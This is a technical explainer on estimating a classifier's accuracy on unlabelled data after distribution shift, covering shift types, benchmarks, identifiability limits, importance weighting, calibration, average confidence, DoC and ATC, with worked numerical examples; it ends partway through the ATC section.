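# Predicting Accuracy Under Distribution Shift: Where Confidence and Ensemble Disagreement Fail

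## Estimating accuracy on new data without labels

A classifier is a trained model that sorts inputs, such as photographs or product reviews, into a fixed set of classes. Its accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly. Developers measure accuracy on labelled examples kept out of training, and the result is a good guide to future accuracy as long as future inputs come from the same distribution. But the distribution often changes. When a hospital replaces its scanner or a wildlife camera moves to another forest, accuracy can drop a long way without any visible sign in the model's output. The people running the model then have plenty of new inputs but no labels for them. Accuracy estimation under distribution shift is the attempt to work out how accurate the model is on those unlabelled inputs.

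A random sample of four hundred correctly labelled inputs is enough to estimate a model's accuracy on new data to within about five percentage points, but the labels can be slow or hard to get. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, report that a bank may learn of a fraud only after an investigation or a chargeback, and of a loan default only months after lending. In medicine, labelling needs a specialist. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, mention hospitals whose MRI protocols differ from those behind a model's training data, and which may have no expert annotations to check the model against.

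### The set-up

Training and validation data come from the source distribution, and new inputs come from the target distribution. The probability of drawing input $x$ with label $y$ is $p_S(x,y)$ on source and $p_T(x,y)$ on target. An accuracy estimator takes the classifier $f$, labelled source examples that $f$ did not train on, and unlabelled target inputs. It returns a single estimate of the probability that $f(x)=y$ on target. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) frames the problem this way and stresses that $f$ stays fixed, because the goal is to measure the model's accuracy rather than improve it.

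Most estimators work from the model's outputs. For each input a neural classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit $z_j$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. A confidence of 0.67 can be read as a 67% chance of being right only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Developers can also train an ensemble, a set of models for the same task that may differ only in their random starting point. How often these models disagree is another signal that needs no labels.

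How well the signals predict accuracy depends on what has changed. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not, so $p_T(y \mid x)=p_S(y \mid x)$. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, give the example of clinical decision tools developed mostly on white patients and later used on a more diverse population. The mix of patients changes, but a given set of symptoms and test results is assumed to carry the same risk as before.

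Under label shift, the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not, so $p_T(x \mid y)=p_S(x \mid y)$. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, motivate this assumption with medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. During an outbreak, many more patients have the disease, but their symptoms are much the same as before.

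### What researchers test on

Papers on the subject use the same few families of test data. All of these have target labels, which researchers hide from the estimator and later use to check its estimates.

Corrupted images are the most common target data. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital artefact, at five severities each, to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C does the same to CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes. Each corrupted image keeps the label of the clean one, so researchers get dozens of target sets at controlled severities without labelling any new images. However, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten estimators on 29 target datasets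 and found that most of the estimators do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10.1 they took 2,000 new images from the same parent collection, and two of the paper's authors did the labelling that students had done for the original. For ImageNetV2 they took 10,000 images from Flickr, from a similar period, and had crowd workers label them under the original instructions. Even with so mild a shift, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images rather than overfitting to the old test sets, because the models that had gained the most on the old sets also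 did best on the new ones.

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) tests models on subgroups that were missing from training. It merges ImageNet classes into broad superclasses, then splits the members of each superclass between source and target. A model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then be tested on Dalmatians. The four tasks, Entity-13, Entity-30, Living-17 and Nonliving-26, are named for their number of superclasses. Standard models lost more than 30% of accuracy in most cases. Human annotators lost very little on a simpler two-way version of the task, so the new images are reasonable test cases.

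*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with shifts that occur in real use, including tissue slides from a hospital absent from training, animals in front of new cameras, satellite images from later years, and reviews by new customers. One model classifies land use correctly in 55.3% of satellite images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. *WILDS* uses "subpopulation shift" for a change in the proportions of groups already covered in training, which is much milder than what BREEDS means by the term. Because WILDS includes only datasets on which accuracy drops substantially, it is a fair test of whether an estimator detects a drop but a poor test of whether it raises false alarms.

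### Two ways to mark an estimator

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. If the estimates are 85% and 60% and the true accuracies are 80% and 40%, the MAE is 12.5 points. MAE treats overestimates and underestimates the same, which is a drawback when overestimates are the dangerous mistake.

Many papers report a correlation instead of an MAE, because only a few methods return an accuracy. The rest return a score that is supposed to rise with accuracy, which can't be used to compute an MAE. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in true accuracy that a straight-line fit to the estimator's scores explains. Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ compares only the order of the scores with the order of the true accuracies, and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

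Papers also differ in whether they correlate scores with accuracy across datasets or across models. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) includes a protocol that keeps one classifier and varies the dataset, which tests whether a score can identify the harder datasets. ODP-Bench tests whether a score can identify the better models by keeping the dataset fixed and varying the model. A hospital with one model and one new scanner has only one data point, so it can't compute either correlation.

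It needs a number, and a high correlation does not supply one. Consider the laziest estimator possible, which reports the source accuracy as the target accuracy. On the re-collected ImageNet, Recht and colleagues found that a straight line fits the results well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

The models' ranking hardly changed, so using each model's original test accuracy as the estimate would give a nearly perfect correlation with accuracy on the new data. The estimates would also be about 11 points too high for nearly every model. ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, and the much older AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. Correcting the estimates requires the slope and intercept of the line relating the two accuracies, and fitting that line requires the missing target labels. Values from another shift can't be used with confidence either, since the slope on CIFAR-10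 was 1.69.

Real estimators show the same weakness. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, tested several on corrupted versions of CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart to CIFAR-10. With a ResNet-50 network, estimates from the mean confidence on the target inputs had a rank correlation of 0.986 with the true error. Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which counts the inputs above a confidence threshold, reached 0.989. Both therefore put the datasets in nearly the right order. All the methods did well when the true error was under 40%, but above that, where a warning matters most, these two often underestimated it.

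$R^2$ can also be misleading, because it can be high even when a score ranks models poorly or in reverse. In one ODP-Bench case, $R^2$ was 0.912 but the rank correlation was 0.475, because a few very bad models, far from the rest, inflated $R^2$. In another, $R^2$ was 0.881 and the rank correlation was −0.911, because the score fell as accuracy rose and $R^2$ ignores the direction of the relationship.

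### Identical data, different accuracy

Even an estimator with a low MAE on every benchmark would rest on an assumption, as a small example shows. Suppose a classifier predicts $y=x$ from a single feature $x$ that is either 0 or 1. In the source data, the two classes are equally common, and $x=1$ for 90% of class 1 and 30% of class 0. The classifier is therefore right on 90% of class 1 and 70% of class 0, or 80% overall. In the source data, 60% of inputs have $x=1$, but in the target data 78% do.

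Suppose the change is label shift, and let $q$ be the new frequency of class 1. The feature's distribution within each class is unchanged, so $0.9q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.78$, which gives $q = 0.8$. The accuracy is then $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.7$, or 86%. Lipton and colleagues estimate class frequencies from a classifier's predictions in the same way. Their method works even with a poor classifier, provided its confusion matrix, the table of predicted classes against true ones, is invertible. Here that only requires 0.9 and 0.3 to differ. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves a version for grouped data, in which per-class error rates from the source data and class frequencies estimated on the target data determine the target error.

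Suppose instead that the shift is a covariate shift, so the probability of each class given the input is the same in the new data as in the source data. In the source data, an input with $x=1$ belongs to class 1 in 75% of cases, and an input with $x=0$ belongs to class 0 in 87.5%. The accuracy on the new data is therefore $0.78 \times 0.75 + 0.22 \times 0.875$, or 77.75%.

| Share of all inputs (%) | Source | Target under label shift | Target under covariate shift |
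|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, class 1 (right) | 45 | 72 | 58.5 |
| x = 1, class 0 (wrong) | 15 | 6 | 19.5 |
| x = 0, class 0 (right) | 35 | 14 | 19.25 |
| x = 0, class 1 (wrong) | 5 | 8 | 2.75 |
| All inputs with x = 1 | 60 | 78 | 78 |
| Accuracy | 80 | 86 | 77.75 |

So the model's accuracy has either risen six points or fallen a little over two, and the unlabelled data are the same in both cases. More inputs would only make the 78% estimate more precise. The model's outputs don't help either, because logits, confidences and ensemble votes are all functions of $x$ and so have the same distribution in both columns. Any estimator must therefore return the same answer for both. Since the two accuracies are 8.25 points apart, that answer is off by more than four points in at least one of them.

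Accuracy can be higher or lower than in these two cases. If $a$ is the chance of class 1 when $x=1$ on target, and $b$ the chance of class 0 when $x=0$, the accuracy is $0.78a+0.22b$. Without any assumptions, $a$ and $b$ can take any value between 0 and 1, and so can the accuracy. Accuracy can also fall when the input distribution stays the same. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) includes such a case, in which the labels are randomly corrupted. If a quarter of the labels in the small example flipped at random, accuracy would fall from 80% to 65%, but the unlabelled data would look exactly like source data.

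### The general result

Garg and colleagues proved that the example is typical. Perfect knowledge of the source distribution $p_S(x,y)$ and the target input distribution $p_T(x)$ uniquely determines, or identifies, the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if it also identifies $p_T(y \mid x)$. The proof is short and needs only two classes.

One direction is immediate, because if only one $p_T(y \mid x)$ is possible, combining it with $p_T(x)$ gives the whole target distribution, which determines the accuracy of any classifier.

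For the other direction, suppose that two candidates, $p(y \mid x)$ and $p'(y \mid x)$, both fit everything known, and that they differ on some set of inputs that has positive probability on target. Build a classifier to exploit the difference. Wherever $p$ gives class 1 a higher probability than $p'$ does, let it predict class 0. Wherever $p$ gives class 1 a lower probability, let it predict class 1. Elsewhere it may predict anything. At every input where the candidates differ, this classifier is wrong more often under $p$ than under $p'$, and the excess is exactly the difference between the two probabilities. Averaged over the target inputs,

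$$\text{error under } p - \text{error under } p' = \int \left| p(1 \mid x) - p'(1 \mid x) \right| \, p_T(x)\, dx > 0.$$

The same evidence is therefore consistent with two different accuracies for this classifier. Accuracy can be identified for every classifier only if there is no second candidate, which is the theorem's claim.

Since $p_T(y \mid x)$ also determines the best possible predictor on the target distribution, Garg and colleagues conclude that identifying accuracy is in general as hard as identifying that predictor, so no estimator works for all kinds of shift. Their own example replaces the binary feature with two bell curves, one per class. In that example, the error under covariate shift differs from the error under label shift for every classifier.

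However, the proof for an "arbitrary classifier" picks that classifier to fit the two candidates, while a practitioner has one particular model. A weaker assumption is enough to estimate that model's accuracy. In the small example, the accuracy is $0.78a+0.22b$, and many pairs of $a$ and $b$ give the same value, so the assumption only has to determine this weighted average, not $a$ and $b$ themselves. Estimators based on confidence or disagreement make assumptions of this kind about how the model's outputs relate to its mistakes, for instance that the model is still calibrated on the new data. Such an assumption may well hold more often than covariate shift does, but nobody can check it without target labels.

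*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) finds the same limit for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels: two target distributions can match in everything observable and still need different settings. Han, Qu and colleagues note that covariate shift, label shift or another link between the source and target distributions removes this difficulty by ruling out most candidate target distributions.

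Stavropoulos (2026) works with upper bounds on the target error in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*. The standard bound is the sum of the source error, a discrepancy that can be estimated from unlabelled data, and a joint error. The joint error is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in a chosen family achieves. Some control over it is necessary, but estimating it generally requires target labels. In the small example, where the family contains all four possible classifiers, the joint error is 34% under label shift and 42.25% under covariate shift.

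### Importance weighting and where it stops

When covariate shift does hold, the standard estimator is importance weighting. It goes through the labelled source examples, marks each as right or wrong, and counts each one in proportion to how much more common its input has become:

$$\text{target error} = \mathbb{E}_{S}\!\left[\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\right]$$

In the small example, inputs with $x=1$ get the weight 0.78/0.60 = 1.3, and inputs with $x=0$ get 0.22/0.40 = 0.55. Mistakes on these two groups make up 15% and 5% of all source inputs. After weighting, they become 19.5% and 2.75%, which again add up to an error of 22.25%. Under label shift, the same method uses weights on the classes, here 1.6 for class 1 and 0.4 for class 0.

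The ratio requires source data wherever there are target data. Ulichney and Coston state this as a separate assumption, that $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$ never exceeds some finite bound. Suppose that a tenth of the target inputs had a third value, $x=2$, which never occurs in the source data, while the rest kept their 78 to 22 split. The covariate shift assumption would still determine the accuracy on the other nine tenths. On the tenth with $x=2$, the classifier could be always right or always wrong, so the overall accuracy could be anywhere between about 70% and 80%. If half the inputs had $x=2$, the range would be fifty percentage points wide. Testing on dalmatians after training on poodles, or on photographs with heavy artificial snow, is much closer to this situation than to a change in proportions.

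One way around the gap is to weight by something simpler than the raw input. Garg and colleagues tested weighting by the model's confidence, a single number whose range the source data cover far more easily. On Living-17, after calibration on source data, this method's MAE was 11.05 points when the target had the same subpopulations as the source and 26.96 points when the subpopulations were new. The method assumes that the model is as likely to be right at a given confidence on the target as on the source, which is a strong assumption for unfamiliar animals.

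Ulichney and Coston note that covariate shift is not directly testable from the observable data. Label shift can sometimes be ruled out. In the small example, any mixture of the two classes has a share of $x=1$ between 30% and 90%, so a target share of 95% would rule out label shift, while a share of 78% is consistent with both label shift and covariate shift.

Leest and colleagues show this with a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. The recorded activity of those customers drops, either because people are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a faulty database join has filled in zeros for people who listen as much as ever. The researchers simulated both cases and estimated the model's F1-score, a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed cancellations against false alarms. Importance weighting was off by 0.01 when behaviour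 had really changed and by 0.16 when the join had failed. Optimal transport, which matches each new record to a labelled old one and copies its label, was off by 0.41 and 0.05 in the same two cases. Assuming that nothing had changed gave errors of 0.12 and 0.09, so each method was better than that assumption in one case and worse in the other. To tell the cases apart, Leest and colleagues use records of the pipeline itself, such as an indicator that a join has failed.

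## Average confidence and its dependence on calibration

The simplest output-based estimator, average confidence (AC), uses a model's mean confidence on the target inputs as the estimate of its accuracy. If the mean confidence is 85%, AC estimates 85% accuracy. It requires no source data and no second model, so papers on accuracy estimation routinely use it as a baseline. But its reliability depends on the model's calibration on the target distribution, and calibration tends to get worse under shift.

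### Measuring and correcting calibration

Let $c(x)$ be the model's confidence on input $x$. The model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$,

$$P\big(f(x)=y \mid c(x)=p\big)=p$$

The probability refers to a particular distribution, so a model can be well calibrated on source and badly calibrated on target.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

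$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that most of the networks they tested had an ECE of 4 to 10%, even on data from the training distribution. A 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 16.5%, while LeNet, a much smaller design from the 1990s, had 4.9%. Training loss falls when a network gives the correct class a higher probability, so a large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce the loss by becoming more confident. It is then overconfident on new inputs.

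Guo and colleagues' remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. Logits of 2, 1 and 0, which give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $T=1$, give 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at $T=2$. The order of the classes does not change, so neither do the predictions or the accuracy. Developers choose the $T$ that makes the labels of a validation set most probable. Fitting this one number cut the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, which fits a whole matrix of weights to the logits, overfitted the small validation set and raised the ECE to 25.5%. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026), temperature scaling was still the dominant correction of its kind in July 2026. But Guo and colleagues assumed that the training, validation and test data all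 come from the same distribution.

### How far off AC and DoC are

Difference of confidences (DoC) starts from the source accuracy and subtracts the drop in mean confidence. Write $a_S$ and $a_T$ for the accuracies on source and target, and $\bar c_S$ and $\bar c_T$ for the mean confidences. The two estimates of $a_T$ are

$$\text{AC}=\bar c_T,\qquad \text{DoC}=a_S-(\bar c_S-\bar c_T)$$

Some papers state both as error rates, in which case one minus the estimate gives the accuracy.

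Subtracting the true target accuracy gives the mistake each estimator makes:

$$\text{AC}-a_T=\bar c_T-a_T$$

$$\text{DoC}-a_T=(\bar c_T-a_T)-(\bar c_S-a_S)$$

For any model and any shift, AC's error is the gap between mean confidence and accuracy on the target data, and DoC's error is the change in that gap from source to target. If the model is calibrated on the source data, the source gap is zero, so the two estimators give the same estimate.

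Suppose that a model has these results:

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 90 | 60 |
| Mean confidence (%) | 95 | 85 |
| Gap (points) | 5 | 25 |

AC gives 85%, which is 25 points too high. DoC gives 90 − 10 = 80%, which is 20 points too high. DoC removes the 5 points of overconfidence already present on the source data, but not the 20 added by the shift. It can never improve on AC by more than the source gap. It improves on AC whenever the two gaps have the same sign and the target gap is more than half the source gap. If an underconfident model becomes overconfident after the shift, DoC does worse than AC.

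AC doesn't require perfect calibration, because overconfidence on some inputs can offset underconfidence on others. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 on half the inputs and gets 80% of them right, and has a confidence of 0.6 on the other half and gets 70% right. The ECE is ten points, but mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so AC is correct. Since this offsetting can only reduce AC's error, the error is never larger than the ECE. The two are equal when the model is overconfident in every bin.

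### Guillory and colleagues' comparison

DoC comes from Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*. They first asked whether the distance between the source and target inputs predicts the loss of accuracy. Using the features that ImageNet models compute just before their final layer, they tried several distances from the literature on adapting models to new data:

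- Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of the two sets of features
- maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares average similarities within and between the two sets
- the success of a second classifier trained to tell source inputs from target inputs, scored in two ways

They also tried a rotation test, which measures how well the features predict whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

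Each distance has to be converted into an accuracy estimate. Guillory and colleagues fitted a linear regression to predict accuracy drop from distance, using labeled images that had been artificially corrupted. They then applied it to natural shifts, including re-collected ImageNet photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. The results below are averages over twelve kinds of network and six natural shifts.

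| Estimator | Needs labelled shifts | MAE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy, unchanged | No | 23 |
| MMD with regression | Yes | 10 |
| AC | No | 9.2 |
| Difference in mean entropy, with regression | Yes | 7.5 |
| DoC | No | 7.2 |
| DoC with regression | Yes | 5.0 |

The paper calls the version with regression "DoC" and the plain version "DoC-Feat". Its headline error of 5.0 points is for DoC, which was fitted on labelled examples of shift. DoC-Feat was off by 7.2 points, only two points less than AC.

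None of the distances beat AC on natural shifts. They did much better on corruptions held out from the regression, where Fréchet distance and DoC plus regression were both off by 3.9 points and AC by 7.6. So the distances are related to accuracy, but the relationship learned from one family of shifts did not hold for another.

DoC with regression has a milder form of the same problem. Plain DoC assumes that accuracy falls by one point for every point of confidence, but in the example above it fell by three. The regression estimates this rate from labelled shifts, so it predicts accuracy well if the new shift has a similar rate. The rate is different for ImageNet-A, a set of photographs collected to make ImageNet classifiers fail. Accuracy on it was 87 points lower on average. AC was off by 47.6 points and plain DoC by about as much. DoC with regression was off by 38.9 points when fitted on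 corruptions and by 29.3 when fitted on natural shifts.

AC's errors varied widely around their average, even among the ordinary natural shifts. Its estimates were within five points of the true accuracy on the video frames and on one version of the re-collected photographs. Its largest errors were on sketches and renditions, many of which aren't photographs. The regression version of DoC roughly halved those errors, but they were still larger than AC's errors on the remaining datasets.

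### The case for AC

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, argue that researchers have used AC as a baseline without asking when it should work. Two of the paper's authors work at NannyML, whose open-source monitoring library computes the same estimate of accuracy. Their central result is short. If the model is calibrated on target, an input with confidence $c(x)$ has a chance $c(x)$ of being classified correctly. Averaging over the target inputs gives

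$$a_T=\mathbb{E}_T\big[P(f(x)=y\mid c(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_T[c(x)]$$

AC is then unbiased, or right on average. It is also consistent, because the variance of the mean confidence over $n$ inputs is at most $1/(4n)$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. With 500 inputs, the standard deviation is at most 2.2 percentage points. Under the same assumption, the number of correct predictions in a batch is distributed like the number of heads in a series of coin flips with known, unequal probabilities, so AC also provides a confidence interval for the batch's accuracy. Kivimäki and colleagues tested these intervals on simulated data, where each prediction was correct with probability equal to its confidence. The 95% intervals contained the batch's accuracy about 95% of the time.

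The proof relies on the assumption that the model is calibrated on the target, and it places no limit on how far the target is from the source. To test AC when calibration is only approximate, Kivimäki and colleagues trained seven kinds of classifier, none of them neural networks, on simulated data with two features and two classes. They calibrated each on labelled source data with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy. To create a pure covariate shift, they raised the share of hard-to-classify points from 20% to as much as 60%.

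When a straight line was the best boundary between the classes, AC's average error after calibration was 1.3 points, compared with 1.6 for DoC and 4.9 for Average Thresholded Confidence. AC can therefore beat more complex estimators, but its lead over DoC is small, and accuracy fell by only about three points for most of the models. The paper's DoC figures without calibration are best left aside because, for one model, they show an error of 8.5 points with no shift, when the source and target gaps should cancel apart from sampling noise.

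In a second experiment, the best boundary was curved, and two of the classifiers, logistic regression and naive Bayes, were too simple to fit it. After calibration, logistic regression had a calibration error of 0.1% on the source data. Under the strongest shift, its accuracy fell from 80.1% to 51.8%, its calibration error rose to 27.2%, and AC was off by 26.8 points. XGBoost, a more flexible model that combines many decision trees, kept an accuracy of 87.0% under the same shift, and AC was off by 1.0 point.

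Calibration on the source is not enough for AC to predict target accuracy under covariate shift, because a calibrated model can give the same confidence to inputs of very different difficulty. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.8 on a group of source inputs, of which 80% are easy and 20% hard, and it is right on 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. Its accuracy on the group is 0.72 + 0.08 = 80%, so it is calibrated. If the group is 40% easy and 60% hard in the target, the model's accuracy on it falls to 0.36 + 0.24 = 60%, but its confidence is still 0.8. Covariate shift is guaranteed to preserve calibration only if the model's confidence on each input matches its chance of being right on that input.

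For models calibrated on source, AC's error had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the calibration error across models and shifts. This nearly follows from the algebra, since AC's error is the net calibration gap. The correlation was only 0.58 for uncalibrated models in the straight-line experiment, where overconfidence and underconfidence could cancel. In the curved experiment, uncalibrated naive Bayes had a calibration error of 21.4% before any shift, but AC was off by 2.1 points.

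Kivimäki and colleagues also fairly criticize earlier comparisons for not reporting how well calibrated their models were. They point out that AC did worse after temperature scaling in Guillory and colleagues' tests, while Garg and colleagues found that calibrating on source improved nearly every estimate. Both results are possible, because a model's underconfidence on source can offset some of its overconfidence on target, and calibrating on source removes that offset.

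### Calibration decays under shift

The main historical evidence against relying on calibration comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), which compared temperature scaling with several other ways of improving predicted probabilities on image, text and advertising data. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests used 16 kinds of corruption at five severities. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the shift grew, whatever the method, though ensembles held up best. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on mild corruptions and a much higher one on severe ones.

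Ovadia and colleagues simulated a shift in the advertising data, where the task is to predict whether someone will click, by replacing categories such as a product code with random ones. Temperature scaling then gave a worse Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome) than no correction. The advertising model predicts one of two outcomes from a table of features, which contradicts Kivimäki and colleagues' reason for discounting the study, that it covers only image classification with many classes.

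Temperature scaling fails here because $T$ depends only on source data. If the earlier example has two classes and every input within a distribution gets the same confidence, lowering the source confidence from 95% to the source accuracy of 90% requires $T=1.34$. The same $T$ lowers the target confidence from 85% to 78.5%, still 18.5 points above the target accuracy of 60%. Matching the target accuracy would require $T=4.28$, which would lower the source confidence to 67%, far below the source accuracy. Choosing the right temperature for the target requires knowing the target accuracy, which is the quantity to be estimated.

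Newer models have the same problem. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues tested 16 image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of features) on four satellite and aerial classification tasks in *Beyond Accuracy* (August 2026). About half of the encoders had been trained on satellite or aerial images and most of the rest on everyday photographs. Lehmann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each encoder's features, then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. Mean accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud.

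The study reports mean confidence minus accuracy as "signed ECE", which is the error in AC's accuracy estimate. This error was positive for almost every encoder and grew with the severity of the corruption. Under moderate cloud, the encoders trained on satellite and aerial images had a mean ECE of 40.0%, against about 3% on clean images. Fitting a temperature on 400 clean images did not reduce this (40.3%). Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which represents uncertainty about the classifier itself, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud. But it tripled the ECE on clean images, from 3.6% to 10.8%, much as a high temperature would.

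A possible explanation is that corrupting the images changed the satellite-trained encoders' features less. The classifier would then receive nearly the same input as before, so its confidence would fall little even though the features no longer identify the class. Lehmann and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because the evidence is correlational. However, Panopticon, an encoder with similarly stable features, was the least overconfident of all on the inputs whose features changed most.

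They also tested whether low confidence still indicated mistakes. On clean images, a model that abstains on the 10% of inputs with the lowest confidence is more accurate on the rest than on the full set. Under severe shift this gain fell to zero, and for a few encoders it became slightly negative. Part of the drop is arithmetic, because the largest possible gain, reached when every discarded prediction is wrong, is 9.3 points at 84% accuracy but only 1.7 points at 15%.

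A second measure, the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, covers every abstention rate and is zero when every correct prediction ranks above every wrong one. It rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under moderate cloud. Random ordering would give roughly 0.15 at the clean accuracy and 0.37 at an accuracy of 34%. So confidence still helped somewhat to distinguish right predictions from wrong ones under moderate cloud, but much less than on clean images. This matters for any estimator that relies on the order of the confidences, even if it ignores their exact values.

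### Overconfidence in changing radar conditions

Real shifts can be as damaging as synthetic ones. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (November 2026), Zang, Lin and colleagues used 71 radar recordings of the sea off Yantai, China, made over three days in changing conditions. They trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, and estimated each detector's error rate on the other 70. To keep the many easy recordings from hiding the failures, they averaged the estimation error within bands of true error rate and weighted the bands equally.

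On the task of telling targets from background, AC was off by 32.2 points on this measure and DoC by 31.5. DoC's correction for the source gap hardly helped, so most of the overconfidence must have arisen on the target distribution. AC's estimates were worst for the detectors that failed most badly, which are the ones an operator most needs to find.

Zang and colleagues trace the problem to the classes that a detector predicts. If it reports a target in 40% of radar cells when only 10% contain one, at least 30% of its predictions must be wrong. But if its confidence is 99% in every cell, AC estimates the error at 1%. They prove that AC's estimate equals the distance between the detector's output probabilities and its own predicted labels, and that no other set of labels would give a smaller distance. AC can overestimate the error when a model is underconfident, but it must underestimate the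 error when its estimate is below the mismatch between predicted and true class frequencies, as in the radar example.

An alternative to average confidence (AC) measures the distance from the output probabilities to the class frequencies in the training data. Its error estimate was off by 3.8 points, and a version with a threshold was off by 2.2. With five classes, the two were off by 9.5 and 6.2 points, and AC by 38.3. The improvement depends on the added assumption that class frequencies are the same in the new data as in training. If targets made up 10% of cells in training but 20% in the new data, the alternative would estimate a ten-point error for a perfect detector that was fully confident in every prediction, while AC would correctly estimate zero.

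## Average Thresholded Confidence

Average confidence (AC) is accurate only if a model's confidence values are right on average. Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed, instead estimates accuracy as the share of target inputs whose confidence is above a threshold fitted on source data. The estimate depends only on which side of the threshold each input falls, so it can still be good when the model is badly overconfident. Li and colleagues fairly call the method "heuristic yet effective", since it does well on many benchmarks but nothing guarantees that the threshold will suit the target data.

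### The algorithm

ATC needs a score that tends to be higher when the model is right. Garg and colleagues tried two, both functions of the model's output probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_k$:

$$s_{\text{conf}}=\max_j p_j,\qquad s_{\text{ent}}=\sum_j p_j\log p_j$$

The first is the model's confidence. The second is negative entropy, which reaches its maximum of zero when one class has all the probability and its minimum when all classes are equally likely. The method then has five steps:

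1. Fit a temperature on labelled source validation data. (This step is optional, but it usually helps.)
2. Compute the model's error rate on the validation data and the score of each validation input.
3. Choose a threshold $t$ such that the share of validation inputs scoring below $t$ equals the error rate.
4. Compute the scores of the unlabelled target inputs in the same way.
5. Report the share of target inputs scoring at least $t$ as the estimated accuracy.

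Here are ten invented validation inputs for a model with three classes. The largest probability comes first, so it is the confidence.

| Input | Output probabilities | Negative entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.11 | right |
| B | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | −0.22 | right |
| C | 0.92, 0.05, 0.03 | −0.33 | right |
| D | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | −0.36 | wrong |
| E | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | −0.52 | right |
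| F | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | −0.61 | right |
| G | 0.72, 0.14, 0.14 | −0.79 | right |
| H | 0.66, 0.33, 0.01 | −0.69 | right |
| I | 0.58, 0.22, 0.20 | −0.97 | wrong |
| J | 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | −1.07 | wrong |

The model gets three of the ten wrong, so exactly three scores must fall below the threshold. With confidence as the score, H, I and J have the lowest three, and any threshold between 0.66 and 0.72 works, such as 0.70. If 550 of 1,000 target inputs have a confidence of at least 0.70, ATC estimates an accuracy of 55%.

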